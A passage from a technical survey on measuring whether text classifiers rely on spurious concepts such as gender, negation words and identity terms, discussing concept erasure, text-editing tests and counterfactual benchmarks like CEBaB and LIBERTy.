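| After LEACE, with the classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

LEACE more than halved the gap and lowered accuracy by two points. But refitting the classifier on the edited activations reversed about two thirds of that reduction in the gap, even though no linear classifier could predict gender from them.

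Those two facts are compatible because LEACE makes men and women equal *overall*, not within each profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) proves that when a label and a concept are correlated, a linear score that is informative about the label can't hide the concept both overall and among texts with the same label. Suppose that 90% of the women and 10% of the men in a dataset are nurses, and the rest are professors. Among the men, nurses have an average score of 1 and professors 0, so men average 0.1. If the same held for women, they would average 0.9. To bring them down to 0.1 while keeping the professions one unit apart, female nurses must average 0.2 and female professors −0.8. The score no longer reveals gender overall, but it clearly separates women from men among nurses, and a cut-off at 0.5 would miss many of the female nurses. This may partly explain why the gender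 gap returned in BERT, though the proof doesn't establish how large the remaining difference must be or in which direction it runs.

He and colleagues propose removing the differences between men and women *within* each label. They tested this on images, including chest X-rays in which 88% of patients with a chest tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. After LEACE, a classifier could still detect the tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. The new method recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear classifiers had lost with LEACE, and it left about as much information about the tubes within each diagnosis as LEACE did.

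Comparing within labels is the better way to test reliance, because the difference between female and male nurses has much less to do with profession. In the earlier example with praise and exclamation marks, the difference of averages was $e + 0.8p$, but it would have been $e$ if computed only from sentences with praise. Comparing within labels requires male nurses or female professors, however, and the ambiguous set has neither.

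### How far to trust the person's judgement

SHIFT uses a person's knowledge in place of the exceptions missing from the training data. The person knows that "she" is irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse, even though the training data can't show it. The person's judgement was good in this experiment. For Pythia, removing the features the person rejected gave the same profession accuracy as removing the 55 features identified using balanced labels, and higher accuracy on the worst group. For Gemma, profession accuracy was about five points lower with the person's choices.

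A feature's name may still not describe everything the feature represents. The autoencoders learned their features from general web text, where "she" probably occurs near "nurse" more often than "he" does. Suppose that a feature responding to "she" adds one unit of "female" and 0.3 units of "nurse" to the activation. Removing it would remove some correct evidence of nursing from biographies of female nurses and some false evidence from those of female professors, but would not affect those of male nurses. The person inspecting the feature sees a list of texts containing "she" and can't tell from it that the feature also adds "nurse".

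The feature could also be more active on "she" in a hospital than on "she" in a lecture hall, so its strength would also carry information about profession. The person might notice this in a list of the texts where the feature is most active, but only if they were looking for it. One check is to remove the feature from women's biographies only. If the scores of nurses and professors change by different amounts, the feature carries more than gender. This check again requires labelled biographies of female professors, though far fewer than training a classifier would.

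The retrained classifiers reached about the same accuracy as those trained on the balanced set, so any loss of this kind did little harm here. However, gender is an easy case because pronouns and first names are simple to recognise and plainly irrelevant to the task. A feature for maternity wards would be much harder to judge because it concerns both women and nursing, and two careful people could disagree about whether to remove it. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that labels may vary between annotators, but they don't report how much the results would change if someone else made the decisions.

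## Word patterns and identity terms: editing the text

Marks and colleagues needed a person to decide what each feature meant. Word patterns are easier to identify, because a line of code can check whether a sentence contains "never". In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose such patterns, then edited them out of texts to test whether trained classifiers used them.

Their main task is natural language inference, in which the classifier decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Two shortcuts in this task are well known. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, reported that negation correlates strongly with certain labels, and that a simple classifier could correctly label about 67% of one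 standard dataset and 53% of another, MNLI, without seeing the premise. HANS, a test set from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen's *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), detects whether classifiers treat shared words as a sign of entailment. For example, "The singer thanked the driver" and "The driver thanked the singer" share every word, but neither implies the other.

### From a pattern to a test

Ravuru and Srivastava gave GPT-4o 5,000 MNLI training pairs in batches, without their labels. GPT-4o wrote each pattern it proposed as code that returns true or false for any pair. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172 of the 625 patterns. The researchers kept those that occurred with a label more often than chance would explain, both in one part of the data and a held-out part. They then ranked these patterns by strength, frequency and how well each predicted its label, and took the top ten.

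Next they screened the patterns on pairs where the pattern suggests the wrong label, such as a hypothesis that contains "never" but follows from the premise. A classifier that uses "never" as a sign of contradiction should wrongly label these pairs "contradiction" more often than it does pairs without "never". All ten patterns passed for both classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa (a later model of the same kind). But pairs with "never" may differ from other pairs in many ways, so passing is only weak evidence that a classifier uses the pattern.

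The last stage is the edit. GPT-4o rewrote each pair as lightly as it could so that the code no longer detected the pattern but the true label stayed the same. A second model, Qwen3-32B, labelled the new pair without seeing the old label, and the edit counted only if the two labels agreed. If $x$ is the original, $x'$ the edited version and $y_k$ the label that goes with the pattern, the effect is

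$$\Delta p = p(y_k \mid x') - p(y_k \mid x).$$

If removing "never" lowers the average probability of "contradiction" from 0.90 to 0.82, the effect is −8 points. A model counts as using a pattern if removing it lowers the average by more than 3 points with a p-value below 0.01.

### Nine patterns in BERT, six in RoBERTa

Ravuru and Srivastava trained each classifier three times on MNLI, and the verdicts were the same every time. The odds ratio in the table compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern.

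| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Effect (points) | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared words exceed half of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
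| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | Yes | No |
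| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | No | No |

BERT's nine patterns cover about three concepts: shared words, negative or absolute words, and length. RoBERTa's six patterns cover the same three. The models differ only on narrower combinations, and the evidence for a difference is strongest for the pattern with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis. In one training run, removing this pattern barely changed RoBERTa's probabilities (p = 0.91), although it had an odds ratio of 5.39.

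The pattern with the highest odds ratio is a weaker example of a correlation that the classifiers ignore. Of the pairs that contain it, 83% are contradictions, so the odds of contradiction are about 5 to 1, compared with about 1 to 2 for other pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither model uses it. But its average effect of −7.4 points is larger than the effects of two patterns that BERT is counted as using, and it rests on only 27 pairs. They estimate that a test with so few pairs would detect an effect of the observed strength only about a third of the time, so BERT may well use this pattern too.

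### What else an edit changes

When a pair contained several patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, and each pattern that the code confirmed was gone was assigned the whole change. If removing a negation word lowers the probability of "contradiction" by 8 points and removing an absolute word does nothing, removing them together gives both an effect of −8. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat each figure as an upper bound on the pattern's own contribution.

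The edits can also change a sentence's meaning. A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that the original label still fit in 94 of them, 45 of 50 from MNLI and 49 of 50 from a toxicity dataset. The MNLI failures were borderline, such as "never" softened to "rarely". Even a few failures matter because the effects are also small. If 10% of the edits weaken a contradiction and the classifier correctly lowers its probability by 60 points on those, the average falls by 6 points even if the classifier uses no shortcut. Changes in meaning can't fully explain the three patterns that only BERT uses, because RoBERTa was tested on the same edits and should respond to a real change of meaning at least as well.

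The edits to overlap patterns affected the two models almost equally. But on the HANS pairs that test lexical overlap, where the right answer is never entailment, BERT was right 10% of the time and RoBERTa 81%. The edits therefore detect some dependence on shared words but are a poor measure of how badly it misleads the model. Shared words are also fair evidence of entailment in many ordinary pairs. Removing them requires a lot of rewriting, and a control edit that rewrote as much but kept the overlap would show how much of the 11 to 15 points comes from rewriting alone.

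Even a successful edit may remove the words but keep the concept. In an example from the paper, the original hypothesis is that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form because no one knows the style. In the edited version, the temples "cannot" take that form because the style is "unknown". The negation pattern's word list includes "can't" and "not" but not "cannot", so the code returns false, though the sentence is as negative as before. The effect of −7.9 points for negation therefore measures reliance on particular negation words, and a classifier could rely on the concept of negation far more than that.

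### Identity terms in toxicity detection

Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the procedure on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not. Six of the ten selected patterns contain terms for religious, racial or sexual identities. Together, these six cover all of the dataset's eight identity groups except "male" and "female", although GPT-4o never saw the identity labels. Selecting the ten single words most associated with the toxicity labels would have produced only insults.

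All ten patterns had large effects in both models. Removing religious terms lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 points, and removing terms for sexual orientation lowered it by 49. Removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, 67 points. Calling the insult pattern a shortcut is odd, since insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic.

Joint removal matters more here than in MNLI. For example, removing an insult might have an effect of 60 points and removing a religious term an effect of 10. If half the comments with a religious term also contain an insult, joint removal would give the religious term an effect of 40 points. In a stricter test on BERT, GPT-4o removed one pattern and left the others in place. Nine patterns still passed, and only interjections failed. The identity terms therefore have some effect of their own, but it is probably smaller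 than the headline figures.

The probability of "toxic" can drop by 40 or 50 points only if it was high for the original comments. The edits therefore mainly test whether the identity term is necessary for a toxic label, and to some extent it should be, as in "I hate women". Testing whether the term is sufficient, which would be the more troubling fault, would require adding it to harmless comments.

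### Retraining with the patterns

The code that detects a pattern can also sort the training data into groups, such as toxic comments with a religious term and harmless comments with one. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained the last layer of each toxicity classifier on equal numbers of comments from each group. Accuracy on the worst of 16 combinations of label and identity rose from 59.0% to 71.8% in BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% in RoBERTa. An earlier study that used hand-labelled groups reached 70.1%.

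This gain comes at least partly from catching more abuse, because before retraining, BERT did worst on toxic comments that mention Christians. With another training method, using these patterns instead of simpler ones weakened the link between identity and toxicity, which made BERT more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight identities but less accurate on toxic ones.

Retraining only the last layer didn't help on MNLI. The best method there trains the classifier alongside a weak model that sees only the patterns, so the classifier gains less from learning what the patterns already predict. It raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, where guessing gives 50%, from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%.

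Erasing the patterns with LEACE lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by about 15 points, presumably because the patterns correlate with the labels, as gender did with profession.

### Why sentiment words had no effect

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the method to two BERT classifiers trained on film reviews, one on SST-2 sentences and the other on longer IMDB reviews. Every selected pattern was a list of phrases like "superb, excellent, wonderful" or "bad, worst, terrible". On average, a pattern's presence multiplied the odds of its label by about five. Five SST-2 patterns and eight IMDB patterns occurred often enough to test, and BERT used none of them. The average effect was −0.26 points on SST-2 and −0.67 points on IMDB.

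The paper takes this as a success for the method, because sentiment words express the label itself and so aren't shortcuts. But insults express toxicity in the same way, and they had the largest effect of any pattern. A better explanation is that the edits had to preserve the sentiment. To remove "superb" from a positive review, the editor has to leave or add something else positive, such as another adjective or a remark about wanting to see the film again. An IMDB review also contains many other signs of the writer's opinion. The result shows that BERT's label doesn't depend on particular words, which is a good property, but it can't show whether BERT relies on sentiment, because the edits never changed it.

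Other interventions suggest that classifiers do rely on sentiment. Removing the sentiment direction cost Pythia-2.8b most of its above-chance accuracy on reviews. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, using LEACE to erase the eight IMDB patterns that had no effect when edited in the text lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2%. The directions for "superb" and "terrible" presumably carry much of BERT's general representation of sentiment, so erasing them removes information that remained when only the words were edited.

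The most direct test is to reverse a text's sentiment and check whether the model's label changes. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, gave four large prompted models 2,438 pairs of film reviews in which crowd workers had changed as little as possible to reverse the sentiment. DeepSeek Flash labelled both versions correctly in 87.7% of the pairs. Some of the failures may be due to incomplete edits, since the models did worst on reviews edited from negative to positive, where their responses often mentioned leftover criticism or sarcasm.

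### Do prompted large models use the same cues?

BERT and RoBERTa are small by current standards, and they learned these tasks from the datasets that contain the shortcuts. A large model that is only given a prompt may never have trained on the task this way. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight such models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on inference pairs from which they had removed whole classes of words. To rule out memorised answers, they built new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. The hypotheses in 168 of these pairs imitated the style of MNLI, while the writing instructions for another 148 ruled out known cues such as negation in contradictions.

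The measure is the share of its above-chance accuracy that a model keeps after the text is edited, with chance at one third. Without nouns, all eight models kept more on the MNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the pairs without cues (37% to 57%). Qwen3.8-27B, for example, classified about 81% of the MNLI-style pairs correctly and 63% of the others. When only nouns and verbs remained, so that words like "not" and "never" were gone, all seven models tested kept less on the MNLI-style pairs (42% to 59%) than on the pairs without cues (62% to 74%).

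The reversal is good evidence that large models can use the same small words as BERT, but not that they need them. Every model correctly classified 93% to 98% of the intact pairs without cues. When the nouns are removed, a model may rely on "never" only because little else is left. The two sets of pairs also differed in other ways, such as the length of the hypotheses.

The overlap shortcut can also appear in larger, newer models after fine-tuning. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that LLaMA and Qwen models fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI correctly classified only 39.2% and 45.1% of the HANS pairs without entailment, which is worse than guessing. Ravuru and Srivastava's RoBERTa, an older model trained on much more of MNLI, averaged about 50% on such pairs.

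The clearest case of a strong effect in prompted models comes from editing a single sentence. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) asked six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters whether solutions to maths problems were correct. They added an opinion to the end of each solution, saying that it was correct, that it was incorrect, or that the writer was unsure. In a test set where the opinions tended to mislead, the models scored a correct solution above an incorrect one only 11% of the time. These texts are longer than a sentence, but the edit is cleaner than any in MNLI because it leaves the problem and the solution unchanged.

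Their remedy is to classify the text with each of the three opinions and average the probabilities. They assume that an opinion $s$ adds a fixed amount $\lambda(s)$ to the log-odds that the solution itself deserves:

$$\text{logit}\, p(x_s) = \text{logit}\, p^*(x) + \lambda(s).$$

Suppose the three opinions add 3, 0 and −3 to the log-odds. A correct solution with log-odds of 0.5 gets a probability of 0.08 when the opinion is that it is incorrect, and an incorrect one with log-odds of −0.5 gets 0.92 when the opinion is that it is correct. Their averages over all three opinions are 0.56 and 0.44, which puts them in the right order. In the experiment, averaging raised the share of pairs in the right order from 11% to 61%. The models could barely judge the solutions, which helps explain why the opinion had so much influence.

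### Identity terms in prompted moderators

Large models that moderate content often flag text about minorities, but comparing flag rates doesn't show why. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three moderation models on sentences from the web. One of them, Llama-Guard, flagged 38.1% of the sentences that mention transgender people and 21.5% of those that mention cisgender people. But a list of sexual words also flagged 76.8% of the first group and 48.5% of the second, so the two groups differed in more than the identity they mention. A model may also flag too much text in general. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, found that a prompted Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of all harmless content, so a false alarm on a sentence about a minority is by itself weak evidence that the identity term caused it.

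Wang and Song avoided both problems by changing only the identity term. They used 421 sentence templates, 325 of them hateful, and filled each with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The four models' verdicts on the same hateful template differed between groups in 0.9% to 10.5% of cases. If $e_{tg}$ is 1 when the model gets template $t$ wrong for group $g$ and 0 otherwise, the group's excess error is

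$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_t \Big(e_{tg} - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{h \neq g} e_{th}\Big).$$

The largest gaps were in missed hate, the opposite of the error expected from a classifier that treats identity terms as toxic. Hy4 Preview missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than hate in the same sentences about the other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed it 4.4 points more often. On harmless sentences, most differences shrank or vanished when the groups were compared on the same templates. For example, GLM-5.3-Flash had wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, but 8 of those 13 errors involved reclaimed slurs, which occur in the test set only for some groups. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) reports a similar problem in LlamaGuard 3, which often flagged two slurs even where human annotators judged the use reclaimed. In these cases the model seems to react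 more to the slur than to the group or how the speaker uses the word.

Every template names some group, so a model that reacted equally to all seven would show no gap. GLM misclassified at most 3.6% of the harmless statements for each of the other six groups, so a mention alone is unlikely to be enough for a flag.

Wang and Song also added a definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but Hy4's gap for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points, within the margin of error. The definition doesn't list immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Some of a model's reliance on identity terms can therefore come from the prompt's wording, and a developer who copies a definition into the prompt may change which groups the classifier protects.

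## Restaurant reviews, job applications and symptoms: measuring each concept's effect

Ravuru and Srivastava's edits had to leave a text's true label unchanged. To measure how strongly a classifier responds to a concept that should affect the label, researchers need edits that change the concept and allow the label to change too. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) collected thousands of such edits to restaurant reviews. Researchers can use them to check whether other methods that never see the edited text estimate a concept's effect correctly.

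### Rewriting restaurant reviews

Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Crowd workers rewrote them to make one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or unmentioned, and tried to keep the rest the same. In a toy example, one edit of "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" makes the lobster terrible, and another makes the waiter friendly. Five workers labelled the aspects of each text, and five rated it from one to five stars. The result was 15,089 texts. In 99% of the edits, most of the workers agreed that the aspect had the intended value.

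Let $x$ be a text in which a concept has the value $c$, and let $x_{c \to c'}$ be the version in which it has the value $c'$. The *individual causal concept effect* on a classifier $f$ is

$$\mathrm{ICaCE} = f(x_{c \to c'}) - f(x),$$

and the *average causal concept effect* is the mean of these differences over all the pairs. Suppose a classifier gives the lobster review 4 stars and the version with terrible lobster 2. The individual effect is −2. If the same change takes a second review from 5 stars to 4, and leaves a third at 1 because it complains about everything else too, the average effect is −1. When the classifier's output is a probability for each rating, the effect is a list of five differences.

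The table shows the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive, for the human ratings and for a BERT classifier trained on the reviews.

| Aspect | Human ratings | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT's ratings seem to change too much with service and ambiance, but this may be because the averages came from different sets of reviews. In the human ratings, changing service from negative to unmentioned added 0.91 stars, and changing it from unmentioned to positive added another 0.53. These add up to 1.44, but the average change from negative to positive was 0.98. The two figures would match if all three averages came from the same reviews. BERT's ratings rose by 0.89 and 0.45 for the same two steps, close to the human ratings.

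The edits are also less precise than in the toy example. In one pair, the version with negative ambiance is "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and the version meant to leave ambiance out is "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The rating rises from 1 to 5 stars, and this counts as an effect of ambiance in the dataset. Such edits probably matter little to the averages. In 176 cases, two edits of the same review had the same goal, and their ratings mostly differed by at most one star.

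### Estimating the effects without the edits

Abraham and colleagues used seven explanation methods to predict the individual effects on BERT's output. The error is the distance between the predicted list of differences and the list measured with the edit. L2 distance depends on both size and direction, cosine distance only on direction, and the measure in the last column only on size.

| Method | How it estimates the effect | L2 | Cosine | Size |
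|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar review | Uses BERT's output on another real review that has the desired aspects | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | Predicts BERT's output from the aspect labels | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | Removes the concept's directions | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CONEXP | Compares average outputs for the two values | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM | Trains a second model that lacks the concept | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
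| TCAV | Measures the output's sensitivity to a concept direction | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | Divides credit among the concepts | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random guess | | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Looking up a similar review, a simple baseline that Abraham and colleagues included, worked about as well as any other method. TCAV and ConceptSHAP predicted the direction of the effect no better than chance, partly because, unlike the first two methods and CONEXP, they received no information about whether the food had become better or worse. Even so, this is a poor result for methods that people use to explain classifiers.

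Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, had ChatGPT write the edited review and ran the classifier on it. Averaged over the three distances and five classifiers, the error was 0.30 to 0.32, depending on the prompt. The similar-review method had an error of 0.58, and a matching method they trained for the purpose had 0.52. The lowest error, 0.28, came from T5, a much smaller model trained on CEBaB's human edits.

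Gat and colleagues also argue that an explanation should at least be *order-faithful*, meaning that if it ranks one concept change above another, the first has the larger effect. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals always meet this condition, and that any method using only the observed texts can fail it. The proof assumes that the classifier's average output is the same on the approximate counterfactuals as on the true ones, which is hard to achieve with generated text.

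### Writing texts from equations

CEBaB's reference is a crowd worker's judgement of how the review would have read if a concept had been different. In *LIBERTy* (January 2026), Toker, Calderon and colleagues replaced that judgement with a *structural causal model*, a set of equations in which each concept depends on the concepts that influence it and on random noise. They built three datasets for a classifier: interviews with nurses, to predict workplace violence; posts on a medical forum, to predict migraine, sinusitis or influenza; and personal statements by job applicants, to rate on a three-point scale. The texts average 310 to 350 words, so the datasets test classification of short documents rather than sentences.

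For the job applications, two of the equations are

$$E = \mathrm{round}\big(0.4\,(R + A + G) + \varepsilon_E\big), \qquad Q = \mathrm{round}\big(0.3\,(E + V + C + W) + \varepsilon_Q\big).$$

Education $E$ depends on numerical codes for race, age and gender. The applicant's quality $Q$ depends on education, volunteering, certificates and work experience. The $\varepsilon$ terms are noise, and results outside the scale are set to its nearest end. GPT-4o writes the statement from all the concept values except the label.

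To produce the counterfactual text, Toker and colleagues follow three steps:

1. Keep the noise values from the original example.
2. Set the chosen concept to its new value.
3. Recompute every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again from the new values.

The example is a Hispanic woman of 40 with six to ten years of experience, so her race, age and experience each have code 1. The noise is 0.4 for education, 0.1 for certificates and 0.35 for quality. The table shows the effect of changing her gender code from 0 (female) to 1 (male).

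| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 = 1.2, bachelor's | 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 = 1.6, master's |
| Certificates | 0.15 × 2 + 0.1 = 0.4, none | 0.15 × 3 + 0.1 = 0.55, yes |
| Quality | 0.3 × 2 + 0.35 = 0.95, potential hire | 0.3 × 4 + 0.35 = 1.55, recommended |

GPT-4o would therefore write the second statement for a man with a master's degree and a certificate.

Toker and colleagues made GPT-4o pick the most probable word every time, because the randomness chatbots usually have in their word choice could make the second text differ from the first for reasons unrelated to gender. That alone would give one bland text for each combination of values, so they added variety by supplying a *persona* (invented facts about the writer, such as a reason for choosing the career) and a *template* (an outline taken from a real text). They kept both the same within each pair.

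### The total and the direct effect of gender

Comparing these two statements gives the *total effect* of gender, including the effects of everything that follows from it in the model. A classifier that ignored every "he" and "she" but valued degrees would still show a total effect. Changing the gender while keeping the bachelor's degree gives the *direct effect*. In the equations, gender has no direct effect on quality, because $G$ doesn't appear in the formula for $Q$.

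The direct effect measures how much a classifier relies on a concept when the rest of the text is held fixed. The total effect measures how the classifier's ratings would differ if the applicant had been a man and the other details of the applicant's life had changed as the equations specify for men. An employer might care about both, but a large total effect doesn't show that the classifier relies on gender.

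### How well the methods recover the reference effects

Toker and colleagues tested explanation methods on five classifiers. They fine-tuned three (DeBERTa, T5 and a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters) on the generated texts and prompted the other two (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o). The error is again the average of the three distances. The ordering score measures how often a method correctly identifies which of two concept changes raises the probability of a given label more.

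| Method | Error | Ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a fine-tuned encoder | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching with general sentence vectors | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (symptoms only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Matching works like the similar-review method. To estimate the effect of changing "female" to "male", it searches 500 other texts for the three by men that are most similar to the original, averages the classifier's outputs on them, and subtracts the classifier's output on the original. The best version measures similarity with a DeBERTa model fine-tuned to predict the label, so the matches depend more on details relevant to the label and less on hobbies or style.

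The fine-tuned matcher's lead is much smaller for prompted models. Its error was 0.16 when the classifier was also a fine-tuned DeBERTa, but 0.48 for GPT-4o. For Llama, its error was 0.41, and general sentence vectors did about as well at 0.42. On GPT-4o's ratings of job applications, generated counterfactuals had the lowest error, 0.43 against 0.50 for the fine-tuned matcher. So the best method depends on the classifier, and explanations of a prompted model can't be expected to have an error as low as 0.34.

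LEACE removes a concept from the activations, so it makes sense only for concepts that can be absent, such as a fever in a post, and not for an applicant's race. Toker and colleagues therefore tested it only on symptoms and only on the fine-tuned models. On that subset, generated counterfactuals had an error of about 0.59 and the fine-tuned matcher about 0.29, so LEACE comes last in a fair comparison, though not by much.

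An ordering score of 0.49 is about what guessing would produce, but generated counterfactuals scored only 0.10 for Llama on the symptom posts, far below that level. Ties probably explain the low score. If Llama gives the same answer to the original and to every edited version, the method predicts no difference between any two changes, which counts as wrong whenever the reference effects differ.

### Why generated counterfactuals did better on CEBaB

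Toker and colleagues think generated counterfactuals did well on CEBaB because a language model asked to change the food in a review edits a few words, as a crowd worker does. T5's success after training on the workers' edits fits this explanation. In LIBERTy, the reference text is newly written, and other concepts may have changed too. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which wrote the generated counterfactuals, didn't have the equations. It could predict that a change of gender might affect education, but not that this applicant would now have a master's degree.

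Toker and colleagues tried four prompts that gave Gemini different amounts of causal information. They describe the best prompt as the one that named both the concepts to hold fixed and those that might change. In their figures for the three fine-tuned classifiers, however, another prompt did slightly better, with an error of 0.54 against 0.57 and an ordering score of 0.58 against 0.54. The main results may therefore slightly understate how well generated counterfactuals perform, but not by enough to change the ranking.

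Small edits can still be a good way to measure reliance even when their error here is high. An edit that changes "woman" to "man" and leaves the degree alone would score poorly in LIBERTy because it measures the direct effect. Toker and colleagues go too far when they write that comparing methods with human edits doesn't assess causal effects. The difference in the classifier's response to the edited review is a causal effect of the edit, and one can only dispute whether the edit changed the right thing.

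### Which concepts the classifiers respond to

LIBERTy contains the counterfactual texts, so it can also show how strongly each classifier responds to each concept. The measure is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the three labels, or twice the total variation distance. The last column gives the corresponding effect on the true label in the equations.

| Task | Concept changed | DeBERTa | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | True effect |
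|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applications | Education | 1.297 | 0.799 | 0.437 | 0.679 | 1.357 |
| | Experience | 0.285 | 0.756 | 0.381 | 0.727 | 0.866 |
| | Race | 0.715 | 0.522 | 0.374 | 0.417 | 0.636 |
| | Gender | 0.432 | 0.361 | 0.283 | 0.208 | 0.369 |
| | Age | 0.613 | 0.503 | 0.397 | 0.355 | 0.913 |
| Workplace violence | Department | 0.595 | 1.308 | 0.227 | 1.203 | 1.232 |
| | Race | 0.350 | 0.691 | 0.224 | 0.724 | 0.484 |
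| | Gender | 1.192 | 1.314 | 0.227 | 0.594 | 1.271 |
| | Age | 0.758 | 1.045 | 0.226 | 0.300 | 1.154 |

The symptom posts have no true effect to compare with, because in those equations the disease causes the symptoms, not the other way round. GPT-4o responded most to sensitivity to light (0.879), a typical sign of migraine, and least to general weakness (0.215).

In the job applications, GPT-4o's responses to race, gender and age are all below the true effects. Toker and colleagues conclude that the model is largely insensitive to demographic concepts, probably because of how OpenAI trained it after the initial training on text. But in the violence task its response to race is 0.724, well above the true effect of 0.484, and only department has a larger effect on its answers. The prompts may be part of the reason, since the one for the violence task listed gender, age and race among the factors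 linked to violence, and the one for job applications also included an instruction to use demographic information.

These are total effects, however. In the violence task, changing a nurse's race or gender often changes the department too, and GPT-4o responds strongly to departments. In the job applications, race and gender affect education. The equations give a rough estimate of how often the department or education changes, and so of how large the response would be if GPT-4o relied only on that concept.

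| Change | Second concept | How often it changes | GPT-4o's response to it | Expected response | Measured response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's race | Department | 63% | 1.203 | 0.76 | 0.724 |
| Nurse's gender | Department | 49% | 1.203 | 0.59 | 0.594 |
| Applicant's race | Education | 63% | 0.679 | 0.43 | 0.417 |
| Applicant's gender | Education | 40% | 0.679 | 0.27 | 0.208 |

The match is partly luck, because race and gender mostly move the department by one step on its scale, and GPT-4o may respond more or less to such a step than to an average change of department. But for DeBERTa, the same calculation predicts a response of 0.29 to a nurse's gender, and the measured response was 1.192. DeBERTa had learned from labels that depend directly on gender, and it clearly responds to gender itself. GPT-4o's figures can be explained without any direct reliance on race or gender in either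 task, but they can't rule it out, because nobody changed the race while keeping the department the same.

In the violence task, Llama's response was between 0.208 and 0.227 for all seven concepts, including those not in the table. These scores may reflect little more than changes in wording. The measure adds up absolute changes, so random shifts caused by new wording can't cancel out, and even a classifier that used none of the concepts would score above zero. Rewriting the interview with a different irrelevant detail, such as a hobby, would show how much of the 0.2 comes from rewording alone.

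### Invented applicants and assumed causes

The texts and the equations are both invented, which limits what these figures mean. Human annotators found almost all of the intended concept values in the nurse interviews and symptom posts, but only 84.7% of them in the job applications. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o tends to leave out sensitive details. A classifier can't respond to race if a statement never mentions it, so GPT-4o may seem to rely little on such details when rating statements partly because it left them out when writing them.

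Rewriting can also introduce changes that none of the equations specify. One of the published pairs changes an applicant's socioeconomic background from low to medium, with education, experience and everything else the same. The new statement mentions opportunities to lead teams, which the original doesn't. If a classifier rates the new statement higher, the rating may be unrelated to the applicant's background. Toker and colleagues would count the difference as part of the concept's effect, since GPT-4o is part of the process that generates the texts. That is consistent, but the measured effect then reflects GPT-4o's writing as much as the classifier.

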